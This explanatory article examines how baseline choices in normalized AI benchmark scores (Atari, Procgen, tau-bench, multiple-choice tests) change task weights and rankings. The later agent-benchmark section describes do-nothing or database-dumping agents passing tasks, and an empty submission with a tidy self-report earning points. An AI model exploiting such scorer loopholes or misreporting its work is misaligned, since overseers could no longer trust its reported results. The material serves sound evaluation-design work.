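# How the choice of random and human baselines distorts normalized AI benchmark scores

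## What a normalized score is, and how its baselines weight the tasks

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Researchers usually want a single number for a system's results across all the tasks, so that they can rank systems and track progress, and many use normalized scores to get it. Normalizing a score means rescaling the raw result on a task so that one chosen result counts as 0 and another counts as 1, or 100%. The result at 0, the lower baseline, typically comes from something without skill, such as a program that presses buttons at random. The result at 100%, the upper baseline, usually comes from a person. When a developer reports that a system has reached human level on a benchmark, or 60% of it, the claim often depends on which baselines were chosen.

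Rescaling is necessary because tasks are scored in different units. Atari 2600 video games are the classic example. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets learning programs play these games, and reported a human beginner's scores alongside the programs' scores. The beginner averaged 6,087 points at H.E.R.O. and −2 at Boxing, so the average of the two is almost exactly half the H.E.R.O. score. If Boxing awarded 10,000 points per punch, it would dominate the average instead. Games also differ in how hard they are to learn, as Bellemare and colleagues point out, so a gain of 100 points can be trivial in one game and hard to achieve in another.

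Write s for the system's raw score on a task, r for the lower baseline and h for the upper baseline. The normalized score is

z = (s − r) / (h − r)

The divisor, h − r, is the span of the task. A z of 0.5 means the system scored halfway between r and h. A z above 1 means it beat the upper baseline, and a negative z means it did worse than the lower one.

In games, r is usually the average score of a random player and h the score of a human tester. On Atari, the normalized score is called the human-normalized score (HNS), and h comes from a professional games tester at DeepMind. In multiple-choice tests, r is the chance rate, the accuracy of guessing (25% with four options), and h is either a perfect score or the accuracy of a human group. In agent evaluations, where a system uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to complete a longer task, r can be the result of an agent that does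 nothing and h the result of a skilled person.

According to Bellemare and colleagues, equal values of z on two games should ideally mean equally good play. The formula aligns the games at only two points, r and h. Whether 0.5 on one game is as good as 0.5 on another depends on how difficulty grows between r and h, which the formula does not measure.

Statisticians use the same formula outside AI. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) applies it to countries in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) assign a score of 0 to a life expectancy of 20 years and a score of 1 to 85 years, and call these bounds "natural zeros" and "aspirational targets". Economists have studied how such bounds affect a ranking, and their results also apply to benchmarks.

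### The span as a weight

Suppose that systems A and B take the same tasks and that someone averages their normalized scores. On any one task, the difference between the two systems is

(sA − r) / (h − r) − (sB − r) / (h − r) = (sA − sB) / (h − r)

The r in the two numerators cancels. Averaging over all the tasks then gives

mean zA − mean zB = average of (sA − sB) / (h − r)

The left side determines which system ranks higher, and the baselines appear on the right side only in the divisor. Each raw point of difference therefore has a weight of 1 / span, so a point in a game with a span of 10 moves the comparison a hundred times as much as a point in a game with a span of 1,000. In terms of raw points, the plain mean of normalized scores is a weighted mean, although people often call it unweighted. Whoever set the baselines also set the weights, perhaps without meaning to.

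Under a plain mean, r and h therefore affect the ranking only through the relative sizes of the tasks' spans. If both baselines on a task rise by the same amount, every system's normalized score on that task shifts equally, so the gaps between systems don't change. If every span in the benchmark doubles, all the gaps halve and the ranking stays the same.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, derives the same weight for the original Human Development Index, which was an arithmetic mean of three normalized components. One more year of life expectancy adds 1 / (3 × (maximum − minimum)) to a country's index. That is 1/180 with the early bounds of 25 and 85 years, and 1/150 with the bounds of 40 and 90 years that Anand considers reasonable. Switching to the second pair would make a year of life count for a fifth more, even if nobody had argued that longevity deserves more weight.

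Suppose two systems play a racing game and a pinball game. System A scores 30 at racing and 500 at pinball, and System B scores 10 at racing and 1,000 at pinball. The random player scores 0 at both, and the human scores 10 at racing and 1,000 at pinball. A's normalized scores are 3.0 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.75. B's are both 1.0, and so is their mean. By mean score, A leads by a wide margin and appears to be well above human level.

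Now the organizers find a better driver, who scores 100 at racing. The systems' raw scores stay the same, but A's normalized scores become 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.40, and B's become 0.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.55. B leads, and both systems appear well below human level.

| Human score at racing | A's mean | B's mean | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.00 | A |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
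| 40 | 0.625 | 0.625 | tie |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |

The weights cause the reversal. A leads by 20 points at racing, and B leads by 500 at pinball. With a pinball span of 1,000, B's lead normalizes to 0.5. A's lead normalizes to 20 divided by the racing span, which exceeds 0.5 only if that span is below 40.

Changing the lower baseline can produce the same reversal. If the human racing score stays at 10, but the game deducts points for crashes and the random player ends on −40, the racing span becomes 50 and B leads by 1.00 to 0.95. If instead both racing baselines rise by 5 points, to 5 and 15, the means fall to 1.50 for A and 0.75 for B, and A's lead remains 0.75.

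### Medians, caps and ratios

Although r cancels in differences between plain means, it does not cancel in several other statistics that researchers report. The position of zero itself affects those statistics.

One of these is the median, the middle score when the tasks are sorted by score. The table below gives normalized scores for two systems on three tasks, each with a span of 100 points. In the lower two rows, both baselines of task 2 are 20 points higher, so its span is still 100.

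| System and baselines | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| B, original | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| A, task 2 shifted | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| B, task 2 shifted | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

A leads by 0.05 on the mean in both cases. A also leads on the median with the original baselines, but B leads on the median after the shift. A system's median depends on which task falls in the middle of its ranked scores, which depends on each task's z and therefore on where that task's zero lies.

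A cap has a similar effect. Some benchmarks cap each normalized score at 100%, so results above the upper baseline add nothing. In the racing and pinball example with the original human scores, the cap lowers A's racing score from 3.0 to 1.0. A's mean drops to 0.75, and B leads with 1.00. If the racing baselines had been 20 and 30 instead of 0 and 10, the span would still be 10, but A would score exactly 1.0 at racing and B would score −1.0. The cap would change neither score, and A would lead by 0.75 to 0.

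Ratios are the most exposed. The statement that A is twice as good as B compares zA with zB by division, and

zA / zB = (sA − r) / (sB − r)

The upper baseline cancels out of the ratio between two normalized scores on the same task, so for given raw scores the ratio depends only on the random baseline, r. If models A and B have raw scores of 60 and 40, A's normalized score is 1.5 times B's when r is 0, twice B's when r is 20, and three times B's when r is 30. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. "A 50% improvement in normalized score" is also a ratio of this kind, so it depends on r too.

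### Small spans and wrong baselines

A task counts for more in the average when its human score is only slightly higher than its random score, because the divisor is then close to zero and ordinary raw scores become very large normalized ones. Bellemare and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried dividing by the random agent's score alone. In Freeway, where that score is close to 0, agents with 10 to 20 points received normalized scores in the thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got above 1. They also tried normalizing by the range of scores from 37 simple agents. In Zaxxon, the best of those agents scored 2 points and one of the five learning methods scored 3,365, so this one game made that method look far better on average.

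Researchers commonly normalize scores on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, by dividing them by the score of PPO, an established algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small fraction of the tasks then dominates the mean, and recommends using each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores as baselines instead. A large gap between the mean and the median is a warning sign of this. For example, *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports an Atari agent with a mean HNS of 9,620% and a median of 1,146%.

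The span can even be negative. At Boxing, the beginner scored −2, slightly worse than the random agent's −1. With those two results as baselines, the span is −1, and the best learning agent, which scored 44, would receive a normalized score of −45. An agent with a higher raw score would receive an even lower normalized score. Anyone who builds a normalized score has to check for such tasks before averaging.

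A small span also magnifies errors in the baselines. If the measured human score is too high by a small amount e, z changes by about −z × e / span. If the measured random score is too high by e, z changes by about (z − 1) × e / span. A 5-point error is negligible when the span is 1,000 but severe when the span is 10. An error in the human score distorts the results of strong systems most, because its effect grows with z. An error in the random score most distorts the results of systems far above or below human level, and doesn't affect a system exactly at that level.

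Random error in a baseline does not average out either. Suppose the true span is 10 and a short measurement gives 5 or 15 with equal probability. The measured span is correct on average, but the weight is 1 divided by the span, and the average of 1/5 and 1/15 is 0.133, a third more than the correct 0.1. A baseline measured from a few games by one player therefore tends to give its task too much weight, especially when the noise is large relative to the span.

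These errors are hard to notice because every system's score is divided by the same number. If the human tester played one game unusually badly, all systems look better at that game, and the game gains weight in every comparison that uses the reference. Rerunning the systems does not expose the error; only remeasuring the random player or the human can. Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper is about uncertainty in such results, start from scores that are already normalized. To obtain a confidence interval, they draw at random from each system's runs on each task, compute the aggregate (the one number that summarizes all the tasks), and repeat this many times. The runs vary from draw to draw, but r and h stay the same. The interval therefore reflects luck in training and in play, as they intended, but not error in the baselines. If a baseline is wrong, adding runs narrows the interval around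 a value that is still shifted by that error.

### Averages that do not depend on the reference

Computer engineers faced the problem of an arbitrary reference before AI researchers did. They time a machine on several programs and often divide each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned that taking the arithmetic mean of these normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommended the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers.

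In an example from their paper, processor X needs 20 units of time for one program and 40 for another, and processor Y needs 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's relative times are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y appears to be 25% slower than X. With Y as the reference, X's relative times are 2 and 0.5, which have the same mean, so X appears to be 25% slower than Y. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, gives a more extreme example, in which each of two computers comes out 5.05 times as fast as the other, depending on which one is the reference. For X and Y, the geometric mean of the relative times is 1 with either reference, so the two processors tie.

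The reason is simple algebra. Let the normalized score be a pure ratio, s / h, with nothing subtracted. The geometric mean of A's scores divided by that of B's is the nth root of the product of all the ratios

(sA / h) / (sB / h) = sA / sB

Every h cancels, so in the racing and pinball example, where the random player scores 0, A's geometric mean is 1.22 times B's whether the human scores 10 or 100 at racing. SPEC, which publishes standard tests of computer performance, uses a weighted geometric mean for the same reason, explaining that a system that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead under any reference. *how to benchmark 2026* (2026), a draft, treats the rule as rather obvious.

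Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean of normalized times is "consistently wrong" because it does not track the time a user has to wait. He took the X and Y figures with the original weights, 60% for the first program and 40% for the second. Y is faster by the weighted geometric mean, at 23.0 against 26.4, but slower by the weighted average time, at 38 against 28. Smith recommended aggregating the raw results first and normalizing afterwards, if at all.

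That remedy works only when the scores share a unit. A benchmark builder can add times in seconds, or average raw accuracy over several multiple-choice tests before rescaling it, if a correct answer is worth the same in each test. Points in Boxing and H.E.R.O. have no common unit, so adding them isn't useful. For game suites, the choice is still between a mean whose ranking depends on the spans and a geometric mean, which treats a doubling of the score as equally valuable in every game.

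Once a lower baseline enters the formula, the geometric mean loses its independence as well. The ratio on each task is now

(sA − r) / (sB − r)

The human score still cancels, but the random score r does not, so under the geometric mean only the random baseline can change the ranking. Under the plain mean, either baseline can change it by changing the span. Suppose that a random pinball player scores 300 instead of 0. A's margin over that player is then 200 points and B's is 700. With the racing scores unchanged, A's geometric mean falls from 1.22 times B's to 0.93 times B's, and B takes the lead. The two tie when the random score is 250.

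A system that scores at the lower baseline on one task also gets a geometric mean of 0 for the whole benchmark, whatever its other scores. If it scores below the baseline on just one task, the product of its scores is negative and the geometric mean has no sensible value. This is a practical problem because weak systems do score at the level of random play.

The Human Development Index shows the effect on real data. UNDP changed from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010, and Anand calls the new version "extremely sensitive to the lower bound chosen". In the 2010 edition, Zimbabwe's income per head was $176 and the lower bound was $163, so its normalized income was about 0.01. Anand cites Martin Ravallion's calculation that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.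 Anand recommends returning to the arithmetic mean, under which the lower bound is not critical in this way. UNDP has kept the geometric mean, and its 2025 lower bound for income is $100.

### Performance percentiles as an alternative

Human-normalized game scores became common in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) treat the weights as something a competitor could exploit. They require that no algorithm gain an advantage from tasks that are over-represented in a benchmark or from a particular way of normalizing, and they find that the usual evaluation methods fail this requirement.

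Their objection to dividing by another player's score starts from Fleming and Wallace's point that taking the arithmetic mean of the resulting ratios can produce an arbitrary ranking. The ratios also depend on where a task's scores lie. A task with scores between 0 and 1 produces large ratios, while one with scores between 1,000 and 1,001 produces ratios close to 1, although both have the same range.

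They are not satisfied with subtracting a minimum and dividing by the range either. In their example, one task has a minimum of −100, a maximum of 10 and a random policy that scores about 0, while another has a minimum of 10, a maximum of 1,000 and a random policy that scores about 20. After normalization, random play scores 0.91 on the first task and 0.01 on the second, so an algorithm's average score reflects the bounds more than its skill. Using random play as the lower baseline, as the HNS does, would put both random scores at 0, but it would not make the distances above zero comparable.

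A third method uses the best and worst algorithms in the comparison as the two baselines. Jordan and colleagues point out that one terrible entry, such as an algorithm that always chooses the same action, pushes all the other scores up towards 1. That entry also widens the task's span, which reduces the task's weight under the weight formula. A competitor could therefore make a task count for less by submitting an algorithm that fails badly at it.

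Performance percentiles are an alternative that doesn't use the random baseline r or the human baseline h. For each task, researchers run a reference algorithm many times and record its scores. They then replace each score being evaluated with the share of reference runs that it equals or beats. A score that equals or beats 90% of the runs becomes 0.9. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so no task can produce values in the thousands, and changing the units of a game's score has no effect. A raw gain raises the percentile a lot if many reference runs scored between the old and new scores, and only a little if few did.

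This leaves open which algorithm should serve as the reference and how much each task should count. Jordan and colleagues answer both questions with a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to maximize its expected percentile, and the opponent picks a task and a reference algorithm to minimize it. The weights are the proportions in which the opponent mixes its choices at equilibrium, and an algorithm's final score is the weighted average of its expected percentiles. Ten near-copies of a task give the opponent essentially the same options as one copy, so a benchmark designer should gain little by padding the suite with them.

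They tried the procedure on 11 algorithm variants and 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs of every variant on every task. They drew the algorithm's settings at random for each run, so that methods that need careful tuning would score lower. Two variants that adjust their own learning rate came first, with aggregates of 0.46 and 0.44. The next had 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. Even with so many runs, the 95% confidence intervals separated only the top two from the rest.

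The computing time required is a serious obstacle. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues say 3 to 10 is usual in the field, and estimate that five runs on each of some 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 runs per game would take over 500 years for a single algorithm.

The method also loses information about the size of the difference between scores. When two algorithms run independently, the expected percentile of one against the other equals the probability that it scores at least as high. Jordan and colleagues criticize an earlier proposal by Whiteson and colleagues to use that probability, because it gives full marks to an algorithm that always scores 1.0 against one that always scores 0.99. Their own measure does the same. The opponent's choice of references changes how such comparisons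 count in the total, but does not restore the size of the difference.

These scores are also limited as a measure of human level, because the percentiles and their weights come from the algorithms being compared. Adding an algorithm can change all the other scores, so 0.46 in one comparison may not mean the same as 0.46 in another. In principle, a group of people could serve as the reference on each task, but researchers would then need a distribution of human scores for every game. The usual formula needs only one human score per game.

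## What should count as zero in games and agent tasks

In games and tasks that use software tools, benchmark builders can take the lower baseline from several kinds of unskilled player, whose scores on the same task can differ widely. Each baseline removes a different kind of credit that a system could get without skill.

| Lower baseline | Credit it removes | Credit it can leave in |
|---|---|---|
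| Random player | Points for pressing buttons in no particular order | Points for one simple habit, such as always moving up |
| Best constant action | Points for one simple habit | Points for varied but aimless play |
| Doing nothing | Points for leaving things as they are | Points for any activity at all |
| Agent trained without seeing the screen | Points for any habit or timing that works blind | Little, if the training went well |
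| Script without an AI model | Points for work that the surrounding software does | Points for small improvements on the script |
| Unmodified starting state | Work that the benchmark's authors supplied | Easy gains, such as better settings |

Procgen sets the minimum score for each game using a blind agent, which is trained with its view of the game masked. Such an agent can learn that running to the right usually raises its score, but it can't react to an obstacle. In principle it can also learn to press buttons at random or hold one down, so after successful training it should do at least as well as an agent that does either. But the zero then depends on the training algorithm and how long it ran, whereas a random player needs no training.

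### Random play, one held button and no play

Bellemare and colleagues tested a random agent on Atari, along with agents that hold one of the 18 joystick actions for the whole game and agents that hold one action 95% of the time and otherwise act at random. For each game they reported the best agent of each type. In 15 of the 55 games, one of these simple agents beat all five learning methods, but purely random play came first in only two of those 15.

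*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual random and human reference scores for 57 Atari games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the random score is 0 and the human score is 29.6. Bellemare and colleagues' best constant action scored 21.0, and their best learning agent scored 19.1. On a scale where human play is 100%, the learning agent gets 65% if random play is zero, but −22% if the constant action is zero.

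Some agents still do badly at Freeway. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists a published Freeway score of 0 for DreamerV3 with a limit of 100,000 steps of play. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Its HNS is 0%, the same as random play, although holding the joystick in one position earns 21 points more.

In some games the best simple strategy is to do nothing. At Tennis and Double Dunk, a basketball game, an agent that never acts loses no points and finishes on 0. The usual references for Tennis are −23.8 for random play and −8.3 for the human, so a score of 0 normalizes to 154% of human level. The references for Double Dunk are −18.6 and −16.4, so a score of 0 normalizes to 845%. One of the learning agents in Dabney's table scores exactly 0.0 at Tennis, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether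 it played an even match or avoided playing.

Doing nothing, which scores 0, can't replace random play as the lower baseline in these two games, because the human scored below 0 and the span between the baselines would be negative. A stricter lower baseline works only if the human score is above it. In Asterix and Seaquest, Bellemare's beginner scored 620 and 156, slightly less than the 650 and 160 earned by repeating the best single action. DeepMind's tester scored 8,503 and 42,055, far above both that baseline and random play.

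### Scales built from simple agents or from competitors

Bellemare and colleagues tried three ways of normalizing scores, none of which used a human score. The first divided each agent's score by the random agent's, so random play scored 1. This method produced the huge Freeway scores mentioned earlier. No learning agent reached 1 at Asteroids, where the random agent scored 1,527 and the best learning agent scored 907.

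Their second scale set 0 at the worst score and 1 at the best score among 37 simple agents (the random one, 18 constant ones and 18 mostly constant ones). A score above 1 means the learning agent beat all of these simple strategies, but the size of the score is less useful. LSH, a method that compresses the screen into a small set of features, got a normalized score of about 1,680 at Zaxxon, where the simple agents had scored almost nothing. That one result adds about 31 to LSH's mean over 55 games.

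In tests on the raw scores of each game, which need no baselines, LSH was significantly worse than BASS, another of the five methods, in 36 games and significantly better in 17. It also lost more games than it won against two of the other three methods. Its large lead in the mean came from Zaxxon alone and disappeared in the median.

The third scale gave 0 to the worst of the five learning methods on each game and 1 to the best. No game can dominate the average on this scale, but it has no outside standard. At Venture, BASS received 1.0 for 66 points because the other four methods scored 0, although the usual human reference is 1,187.5 points. Bellemare and colleagues therefore recommended this scale only as a complement to other measures.

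### Measuring random play

The HNS went back to random play as its zero, so it requires measuring how well a random player does. In the game Krull, normalized scores can depend heavily on that measurement. The usual references are 1,598 for random play and 2,665.5 for the human, a span of 1,067.5. Current agents score far above both; DreamerV3's published score is 8,171. The table shows how the normalized value of a raw score of 8,000 changes when only the lower baseline changes.

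| Lower baseline at Krull | Its score | Span | Normalized score for 8,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant action (Bellemare and colleagues) | 0 | 2,665.5 | 300% |
| Random play, usual reference | 1,598 | 1,067.5 | 600% |
| Random play, hypothetical | 1,800 | 865.5 | 716% |
| Random play (Bellemare and colleagues) | 1,880 | 785.4 | 779% |

In Krull, the two real measurements of random play differ by 282 points, and switching between them changes the normalized score by almost 180 percentage points and the game's weight in an average by 36%. In Asteroids, the two measurements are further apart, at 719 and 1,527, but the human scored 47,389, so with the higher measurement a raw score of 8,000 normalizes to 14.1% instead of 15.6%.

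The choice of random baseline distorts scores more in Video Pinball than in Krull. With the usual baselines of 16,257 for random play and 17,668 for the human, Dabney's new agent scores about 48,300%. Bellemare and colleagues measured random play at 20,021, above the human score. With that value, the human score minus the random score is negative, and the same agent gets about −28,800%.

Both measurements may be correct, because "random play" can mean several things. Bellemare's random agent picks a new action on every frame, 60 times a second, and its games end after five minutes at most. An agent that holds each random action for several frames moves further in one direction before turning back, and may score differently. The time limit and the way each game starts can also affect the score.

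Researchers rarely remeasure the random player. Lu and colleagues, for example, take their reference scores from DeepMind's 2015 paper and state that they did not estimate them from their own runs. Fixed references are useful because all papers then divide by the same numbers. But if the test conditions have changed since 2015, a random player may no longer score zero on the normalized scale. Running one under the same conditions as the agent would show whether it still does, and this is easy because a random player needs no training.

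### Patched reference values

Dabney and colleagues use a measure called the human gap for how far an agent falls short of human level on each game. It is 1 minus the normalized score, or 0 if the agent is at or above human level. They cap the gap at 1 to avoid extreme values when the human score is below the random score. In their own table the human beats random play in all 57 games, so the cap guards against other reference values, such as Bellemare's for Video Pinball.

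The cap limits the error but doesn't fix the scale. With random play at 20,021, the new agent's 698,045 points would produce a gap of 289, which the cap would reduce to 1, the value for random play. An agent with 10,000 points, worse than both references, would get a normalized score of 426% and a gap of 0. Weaker agents would therefore rank above stronger ones on that game. Leaving the game out or remeasuring both references would be safer.

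Other fixes fill in missing reference scores. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training algorithms on 40 Atari games and takes the references for three of them from a different paper than the rest. The random and human scores are 0 and 3,000 for Elevator Action, 380 and 4,000 for Carnival, and 400 and 3,000 for Air Raid. Such round numbers look more like estimates than averages of recorded games. Bellemare and colleagues measured random play at 1,041 in Elevator Action and 869 in Carnival. If those values held under the new conditions, a random player would be credited with 35% of human level in Elevator Action and 14% in Carnival. Correcting the random score would also shrink the span between random and human scores in Elevator Action from 3,000 to 1,959, giving the game about one and a half times its present weight.

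These three games probably have little effect on the overall result, but the leading algorithms have close scores. The new algorithm's aggregate is 0.935 and the runner-up's is 0.929, a gap the paper treats as indistinguishable from zero.

The same paper tests the algorithms on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs learn to make simulated bodies walk or swim. Here the upper baseline is a program trained with the TD3 algorithm. The expert scores come from one earlier paper and the random scores from another, with one exception. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the random score for the Swimmer task to 0 because they consider it negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on the span and, by the error formula from the previous section, on how far an algorithm is from expert level.

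D4RL, a suite of tasks for learning from recorded behaviour, sets zero at the average score of uniformly random actions over 100 episodes. It sets 100 at the score of a domain expert. For the MuJoCo tasks that expert is a trained program, so a score of 100 on them doesn't show how an agent compares with people.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An agent without skill can pass many of the tasks in some benchmarks, even though its success rate should be zero. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this for τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. An agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a lower published score on the airline tasks, 35%.

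τ-bench checks whether a task is complete by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. On some tasks, it also checks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes if the task requires no text.

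If the do-nothing agent's 38% counts as 0 and a perfect score counts as 100%, GPT-4o's 35% becomes (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%. The next table applies the same conversion to other success rates.

| Raw success rate | Normalized, airline (zero at 38%) | Normalized, retail (zero at 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −5% | 31% |
| 50% | 19% | 47% |
| 69% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 84% | 89% |

The do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, unlike a guesser on a multiple-choice test, who gets different questions right by luck. The GPT-4o agent would have scored at least 38% if it had passed all of those tasks, so its negative normalized score means that it failed some of them, perhaps by granting requests that it should have refused. It may well have solved other tasks that require real changes to the database. Reporting a separate success rate for each group of tasks would show both results,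 which a single normalized score combines.

The do-nothing agent looks even better over repeated trials. τ-bench also reports the chance that an agent passes a task on all of k attempts. This figure falls as k grows if the agent's behavior varies between attempts, but it stays at 38% for the do-nothing agent. A benchmark builder who normalizes these figures therefore has to keep zero at 38% for every k.

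Zhu and colleagues also tested a trivial τ-bench agent that scores higher than one that does nothing. It outputs the entire database, so its reply contains any text a task requires. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent moves code from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, another database system. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new code and gave full marks when both were empty. Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an empty migration earned full marks on those 11. The empty migration beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent read a chapter it was supposed to summarize and then stopped. The scoring software marked the empty submission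 as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

A benchmark can also give credit for work that its own software does. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data source. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the model retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the model had little to decide. The scorer checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, so an empty file with a tidy report received 64.8% of the points.

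### Repairing the test or subtracting the floor

A benchmark builder who knows a trivial agent's score can subtract it, as in the τ-bench table, or change the test so that the trivial agent no longer earns it. Subtraction is easy and makes the scale less misleading, but on a single success rate it can't change the order of the systems, because it shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way.

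The choice of zero also can't separate results that receive the same score. On ComtradeBench, a set of invented records scored 98.7%, the same as the correct records. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues instead let the models make the decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were necessary. With the original software around them, the models tied under either scorer.

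*Beyond Leaderboards* proposes a check that is easy to run before publishing any metric. The builder scores an agent that does nothing and accepts the metric only if a reference agent beats the do-nothing agent by some margin. The paper adds that nobody should train or tune a system against a metric that fails, since the system could improve its score by doing less. The check catches the worst metrics, but a metric can pass even if doing nothing earns a high score. If the do-nothing agent scored 38% and the reference agent 60%, the metric would pass, but a raw score of 0% would still be the wrong zero point for normalization.

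*CogArena* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents take part in interactive behavioural experiments. Its developers tested the scoring with an agent that presses valid keys at random, running it ten times on each of ten tasks. After an early version of this test, they tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that random key presses had passed too easily. The random agent still averages 31.3 overall, partly because it always reaches the end of the experiment and gets full marks for that. The developers publish this figure, so readers can work out that an overall score of 50 is only 27% of the way from random play to 100.

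Benchmark reports do not yet routinely include the results of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues include them as an item in their checklist for such reports, and note that three of the ten benchmarks they assessed (SWE-Lancer, BIRD and Cybench) did not provide them. In their example report for BIRD, a test of database queries, the do-nothing agent scores 0%. A zero is also worth reporting, because it confirms that the raw success rate needs no adjustment to its zero point.

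When the task is to improve something that already works, an agent that does nothing hands back the original, so some benchmarks use the unmodified starting state as zero. RE-Bench does this with the starting solutions to its AI research tasks. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve the results of a published machine-learning method that people have reproduced and checked. The paper compares their results with those of the original method and of a run that only tunes the method's settings.

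The second comparison matters because a poorly tuned starting point makes progress easy. Suppose the original method reaches 70% accuracy, tuning alone brings it to 78%, the agent reaches 80%, and the target is 90%. The agent has covered half the distance to the target if we measure from the original method, but only a sixth if we measure from the tuned version. The original is the right zero for measuring how much the agent improved the method, and the tuned version is the right zero for checking whether the agent found anything beyond better settings.

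## What should count as zero in multiple-choice tests

Researchers have to measure how a random player scores in a game, but they can calculate how a guesser scores on a multiple-choice test. Someone who picks at random among k options gets 1/k of the questions right on average, no matter how the correct answers are spread over the letters. This chance rate is the usual lower baseline, and a perfect score is the usual upper one. With a for raw accuracy, the normalization formula then gives the chance-corrected accuracy

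c = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On a test with four options, a raw accuracy of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 46.7%.

### Knowing or guessing

The formula follows from a simple model of a test-taker, who knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. All the known questions come out right, and so do 1/k of the others:

a = q + (1 − q) / k

Solving for q gives the formula for c. Under this model, a test-taker who scores 60% on a four-option test knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses another 13.3% correctly.

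Some exams make the same correction by deducting points for wrong answers. With R right and W wrong answers, the score is R − W / (k − 1), so that a guesser gains and loses equally on average. If the test-taker answers all N questions, W equals N − R, and dividing the score by N gives

a − (1 − a) / (k − 1) = (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

This is equivalent to c, with the top and bottom of the fraction multiplied by k. For 60 right and 40 wrong answers on a four-option test, the exam score is 60 − 40/3 = 46.7. The two methods differ only when the test-taker leaves questions blank. If 20 of the 40 wrong answers had been left blank, the exam score would rise to 53.3, but c would stay at 46.7% because blanks count as errors in accuracy.

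Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how well two raters agree, has the same form:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. If the answer key is one rater and the AI system is the other, the observed agreement is the system's accuracy. When the key uses all k letters equally often, the expected agreement is exactly 1/k, no matter how often the system picks each letter, so kappa equals c.

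When correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a preference for one letter therefore doesn't change a guesser's expected score. Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) found such a preference in 28 models on *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark about film, art, theater and games. On questions with at least five options, the models chose A 30.9% of the time, although it was correct only 15.9% of the time. The correct answers were spread almost evenly over the first five letters, so a guesser would gain nothing from favoring A.

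### Which tests the correction favors

Correcting for chance can't change the ranking of systems on a single test with a fixed number of options. It can change their ranking on an average over several tests, because it weights each test by 1 divided by the gap between the chance score and a perfect score. On a test with k options, one raw percentage point becomes k / (k − 1) corrected points, which is 2 with two options, 1.33 with four and 1.11 with ten.

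Suppose two systems take a two-option test and a ten-option test.

| System | Two options, raw | Ten options, raw | Raw mean | Two options, corrected | Ten options, corrected | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 60% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| B | 70% | 62% | 66% | 40% | 57.8% | 48.9% |

B leads on raw accuracy, but A leads after the correction because its 10-point lead on the two-option test grows to 20 points, while B's 12-point lead on the other test grows only to 13.3.

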